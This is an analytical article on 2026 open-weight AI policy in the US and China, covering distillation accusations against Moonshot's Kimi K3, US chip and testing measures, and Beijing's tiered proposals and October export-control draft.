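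Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic statement on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not make anyone safer, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

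Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Open weights have little to do with that, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and hands to the Chinese army. His second fear is misuse, and he thinks open weights may carry more risk there. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale copying of American models, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

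Both sides oppose a ban and accept that release is irreversible, but they disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter assumes that it does. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense takes years to produce and distribute.

His argument is the stronger one on biology, if models reach that level, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than patching software, which a company can do in days. The question is more open on hacking. The letter's point about defenders is stronger for small organizations and governments in poorer countries that can't get the best closed models than for a large bank that can buy them early.

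### Did Moonshot copy American models?

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that his office had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers everywhere do it to some extent, often with their own models. The American complaint is about covert, industrial-scale distillation of a rival's closed model against its owner's wishes.

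China's Commerce Ministry flatly rejected the accusation and also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The two replies are compatible, but the second would matter little if the denial settled the matter. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that much of K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. That could be true even if Moonshot did copy some of Fable's answers.

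The dispute over distillation matters for proliferation because distillation can transfer abilities from a closed model with safeguards to an open model without them. If it works well enough, keeping the best American models closed only delays the spread of their capabilities. The industry letter defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying. Amodei also supports those remedies.

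### What has Washington done?

The White House has so far threatened Chinese developers more than it has punished them. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had by June approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Z.ai is already on the list.

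During the July dispute, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted the administration's comments as an attempt to preserve open AI while taking a hard line on China. In September, Congress advanced a bill with the similar aim of promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

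The firmest measure is a Commerce Department rule on chips, which since 19 November has used license requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in data centers outside China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an article in Singapore's Business Times based on unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses that access entirely. Z.ai had already fallen behind on GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

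A day after the rule took effect, the House committees published their report, which warns American companies against building on Chinese open models. The committees had examined three companies that built on them, including DoorDash, which signed the July letter. They recommend, among other things, building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, and penalizing illicit distillation.

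These measures may slow the development of the next Chinese models. They don't affect weights that people have already downloaded, and warning American businesses will not stop hackers elsewhere.

### Testing before release

One proposal between a ban and unconditional release is for governments to test models and base their decisions on the results. A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy argues in the online journal Just Security that testing could be much faster. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The American and British institutes published their K3 results within a week of the model's launch. *Red Lines* would require the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major release.

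If a company launches a model and posts its weights on the same day, even a three-day assessment comes too late to prevent downloads, though it can still warn defenders and help buyers choose. The K3 release was a better arrangement, even if Moonshot did not intend it as one. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service, and the institutes published their findings four days before the planned release of the weights. But the assessment had no pass mark and could not delay the release. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license.

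Amodei wants the tests to be mandatory before release, and would use the results to judge whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it. The United States could require a test before a model is sold to American customers, but it could not stop a company in Beijing from putting weights online. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to fear them.

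Li calls for both open source and joint work against misuse and loss of control, which leaves room for such an agreement. But nothing in his full texts or the Shanghai reports indicates when a model would be too dangerous to release.

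## Is Beijing willing to keep its strongest models open?

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best AI models. According to the report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the Commerce Ministry had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Officials from the state planning agency also attended. The talks covered the most advanced models, including some not yet released.

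Reuters based its story on three people it did not name because they were not authorized to speak to the press. Two of them said the limits under discussion would apply to open models as well as closed ones. Only one described the harsher ideas of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offense and restricting who may fund AI startups. Officials had not settled the scope, and two of the sources thought any limits might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect. The two agencies and the three companies did not answer its questions.

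Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos against China. This differs from the American worry that open weights will help criminals, because an official who fears Mythos has a reason to want a Chinese equivalent and to keep it from rivals even if criminals would never use it. Beijing's other moves that spring fit this motive. In April the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese technology.

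When Li praised open-source innovation in Dalian on 24 June, these talks were under way, and ministries under his State Council were asking companies about keeping their best models in China. He may not have seen a contradiction, since the limits might cover only later models than those he described. But a foreign minister in the audience would have heard no hint that the supply of models might change.

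### The three-tier proposal

Reuters suggested that a roundtable of legal experts in May might show how such limits would work. The intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, convened it, and an official court journal published a summary. According to Reuters, participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. Under their proposal, developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models to the public, or could offer them only inside China.

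*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, attributes the scheme to one participant, Chen Bing of Nankai University. It also differs from Reuters' version by placing frontier technology in the middle tier, where a company would face export controls and a security assessment but could still publish. The top tier is for core technology that bears on national security, which developers would in principle keep closed or open only within strict limits. A model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 might therefore stay in China under Reuters' version but be released worldwide after a review under Cheung and Wang's.

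Other Chinese scholars have proposed tests based on what a model can do. Huang Li, for example, wants the government to keep a "negative list" of models that developers are barred from opening. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The second test could cover many models, because most good coding models can find some weaknesses.

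None of this was law, and neither was the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, whose lead drafter also favors tiered rules. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote it as a suggestion to future legislators, and no state body had asked them for a bill. Still, the court's decision to host and print Chen's proposal suggests that officials considered the idea respectable.

### Xi's speech and the release of Kimi K3

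Events later in July suggested that Beijing was willing to keep strong models open. On the 17th Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as translated in The Wire China. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for building web pages.

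The government had 11 days after the launch to stop the release of the weights, but Moonshot uploaded them in full on 27 July. Cheung and Wang note that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, had expressed surprise that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released openly.

The release is strong evidence that Beijing was willing to keep K3 open, because officials knew about the model and had discussed limits on models of its kind before allowing the release. It is weaker evidence that Beijing will keep later models open, since the limits might still apply to them.

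Xi's speech is harder to interpret than its line on open source suggests. Xinhua's official summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), includes encouraging open source in the first of his four points, but the second is about awareness of risk and keeping AI "secure and controllable".

### What might change officials' minds?

Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar who edits DigiChina, thinks many readers took the first point and ignored the second. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) connects the two points to a formula Xi has used since 2014, that development and security depend on each other. China's main regulation on generative AI also gives them equal emphasis. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed, so Xi was repeating an old slogan that covers more than open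 weights. Webster concludes that the government is embracing open models but has not decided how to balance them against control.

He has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release, which implies that officials did not find DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably risky. He expects them to step in only when they see a security risk that they cannot reduce in other ways and that outweighs the economic and reputational benefits.

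Foreigners most often mention the risk that dissidents will use open models against the Communist Party. Webster considers this unlikely to lead Beijing to restrict the models. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, and running a private copy of a top model can require millions of dollars of hardware.

Webster takes hacking more seriously. A Chinese open model could help someone attack Chinese systems, or cause a disaster abroad for which the world blames China, as many people did over Covid. But he points out that China was already vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers. An open release would make a real difference only if some attacker had the skill, computing power and motive to harm China and just needed a better model. He isn't sure such an attacker exists.

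A laboratory test or an outbreak showing that a model can help design a new pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. Even then, they could choose a narrower remedy than ending open releases, such as removing dangerous material from training data. They could also require models to refuse certain questions, though this is less useful for models with open weights.

China's lag behind the United States also gives officials a reason to wait, since American developers should encounter any new danger first, and Beijing could use the time to block an upcoming release. Waiting works only if the Americans notice the danger and make it public, and it wouldn't protect China from a danger found only in its own models.

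A closed Chinese model is poor evidence of a government crackdown, because companies might close their models without any order from Beijing. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster thinks was a business decision. It resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

Cheung and Wang are more confident about where policy is going. They write that Beijing is "converging" on tiered rules, and cite the roundtable, the Commerce Ministry talks and a July explainer from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by CCTV. That was thin evidence in August. Their conclusion is more cautious than their headline, since they concede that the scheme was still only under discussion among scholars and state media.

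They are more persuasive on why Beijing would not close everything. Government offices, banks and the army can run an open-weight model offline on secret data without depending on a supplier, as they would with even a closed Chinese model. Webster partly misses this security argument for openness in weighing development against security. But the argument is for giving weights to Chinese users, which Beijing could do without letting foreigners download them.

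### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that partly supports both readings. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Yuyuan Tantian says officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. The meetings Reuters reported were probably part of that process.

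The restrictions would apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian also mentions computation above 10²⁶ operations and performance among the world's top ten, but does not say whether a model would have to meet one or all of these thresholds. The ministries would also ban the export of models trained on "core data", the category most sensitive for national security, and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

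How a company shares a restricted model would matter as much as how strong the model is, as the ministry's spokesperson explained.

| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an app, a website or an online connection to its servers | Not a technology export |
| Published the weights before the rules | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Needs a license, which is close to automatic |
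| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic license |
| Installs it elsewhere abroad | Covered by the export controls |

Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold but is exempt because anyone can already download it. A successor of the same size would need a license. The spokesperson described the process for open-source releases as 即报即出, roughly "file and go", and said the ministries wanted to encourage open source. This is much gentler than the May proposal, under which frontier models would face a security assessment. Cheung and Wang correctly predicted graded rules, but the ministries gave open release one of the easiest routes.

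Even with automatic approval, requiring companies to apply for a license before they publish their largest models would give officials notice of each release and a legal opportunity to stop it, which they did not have before. They could later replace automatic approval with a real review without designing a new system. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters text, likewise describes a way for Chinese developers to keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight.

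Hacking could be the exception. The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The spokesperson said one reason was the danger of such tools reaching "non-state actors", so by October the ministry was publicly citing a worry about proliferation. The spokesperson did not explain whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write attack code. If it would, the easy route for open source would presumably not help, because companies may not export banned technology at all.

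The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which the company had delayed in August, were publicly available while the draft rules were out for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Webster had asked whether Beijing would accept the open release of a model as capable as Mythos. Beijing apparently accepted something close to that with GLM-5.3, then proposed rules that might cover the next such release.

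### Who has registered so far?

The ministries started collecting information without waiting for the final catalogue. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they license or transfer a listed technology abroad. The form includes fields for the recipient and the destination country, which are hard to fill in for weights that anyone can download.

A week later Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. One English version, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), says the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese wording does not mention rights, and registration is weaker than permission. Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) adds that MiniMax registered both recent and unreleased models. That would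 be useful evidence that new open releases can go ahead, but the article does not identify the models or give their size. The original report also came from a state media account that was arguing against the idea of a Chinese "AI ban", and neither company had replied to Reuters.

The founder of a small AI company told Cailian Press that firms like his had been holding back abroad because they had to guess where the limits were. A clear rule could lead them to share more. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now wanted more detailed guidance.

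The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have published a final version by early December. A broader law may follow. On 3 November the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Those standards could include conditions for releasing weights, but so far the agency has only said that it intends to set them.

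### What Li's Wuzhen speech settles

Li spoke in Wuzhen on the same day, while the export draft was still open for comment. His call to encourage open source shows that it still had official support, but he did not mention the draft or any licenses.

Li objected to stretching the idea of national security, as Xi had in July, but the Commerce Ministry had just cited national security as a reason for the draft. The ministry says its rules do not target any country. But it also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li proposed in 2025 and 29 countries joined as founders in July 2026. Some developing countries may therefore get Chinese technology more easily than others.

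The ministry could approve every open release, or keep the two or three strongest models in China, without contradicting anything Li said in Wuzhen. He could describe either policy as encouraging open source while maintaining control over safety.
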